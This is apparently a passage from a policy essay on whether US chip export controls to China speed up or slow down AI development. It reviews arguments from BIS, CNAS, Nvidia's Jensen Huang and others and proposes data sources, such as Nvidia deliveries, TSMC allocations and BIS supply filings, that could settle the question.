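Most supporters of export controls care more about the gap between American and Chinese AI than about how fast the frontier advances. BIS justifies its rules by the need to keep American technology ahead, and McGuire and the Institute for Progress argue mainly from the ratio of American to Chinese compute. The Center for a New American Security's argument bears more directly on speed, because it counts exported chips as lost to American companies and their allies. If that is right, the controls speed up American AI. This is awkward for supporters who also want AI to develop more slowly, because they have to believe that the leaders will use the extra time well.

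Jensen Huang has made the commercial objection to export controls most often. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that he told an interviewer in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The argument is stronger for software than for revenue, because Chinese developers who switch to Huawei's chips stop helping to improve Nvidia's CUDA software. That loss may already be hard to reverse. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market by the time the first H200s arrived in August.

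Phenomenal World argues that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Its main example is DeepSeek, which either managed without restricted American chips, which would show that it didn't need them, or got them illegally, which would show that the ban failed. This argument leaves out how much better DeepSeek's models would have been with ten times as many chips. And if the controls did spur innovation that everyone can use, they sped up AI worldwide, which is a different objection from saying that they hold the industry back.

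The Cairo Review raises a more serious concern about speed, arguing that export controls feed a race for advanced AI and block cooperation on safety, so that neither side can slow down. The opposite argument is that a longer lead gives the leader room to slow down. Both arguments depend on how governments respond to the lead and have little to do with the supply of chips.

### Data that would settle the question

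The most useful missing number is the share of China's lost chips that went to other buyers. Analysts could estimate it from Nvidia's deliveries and waiting times by customer, by checking whether American buyers got chips sooner after sudden changes in supply. These changes include the H20 ban of April 2025, Nvidia's switch of TSMC capacity in March 2026, and its halt to H200 sales in November. TSMC's packaging allocations and memory makers' shipments would show whether packaging or memory limited how many chips could be redirected.

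Researchers could test whether the controls reduced companies' research by repeating the New York Fed comparison with company accounts from 2023 to 2026 and adding research spending as an outcome. Chip toolmakers would be the most informative group because they lost Chinese sales and, unlike Nvidia, had no queue of other customers.

The return flow from China is harder to measure because laboratories keep private their records of when they first tried a method and whether they took it from a Chinese paper. But a confidential survey of their researchers would give a better estimate of q than citations do.

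BIS already has part of the evidence on supply, because the H200 rule requires exporters to file supply data. That data could show how many of the 3.4 million chips requested by May had American buyers waiting for them.
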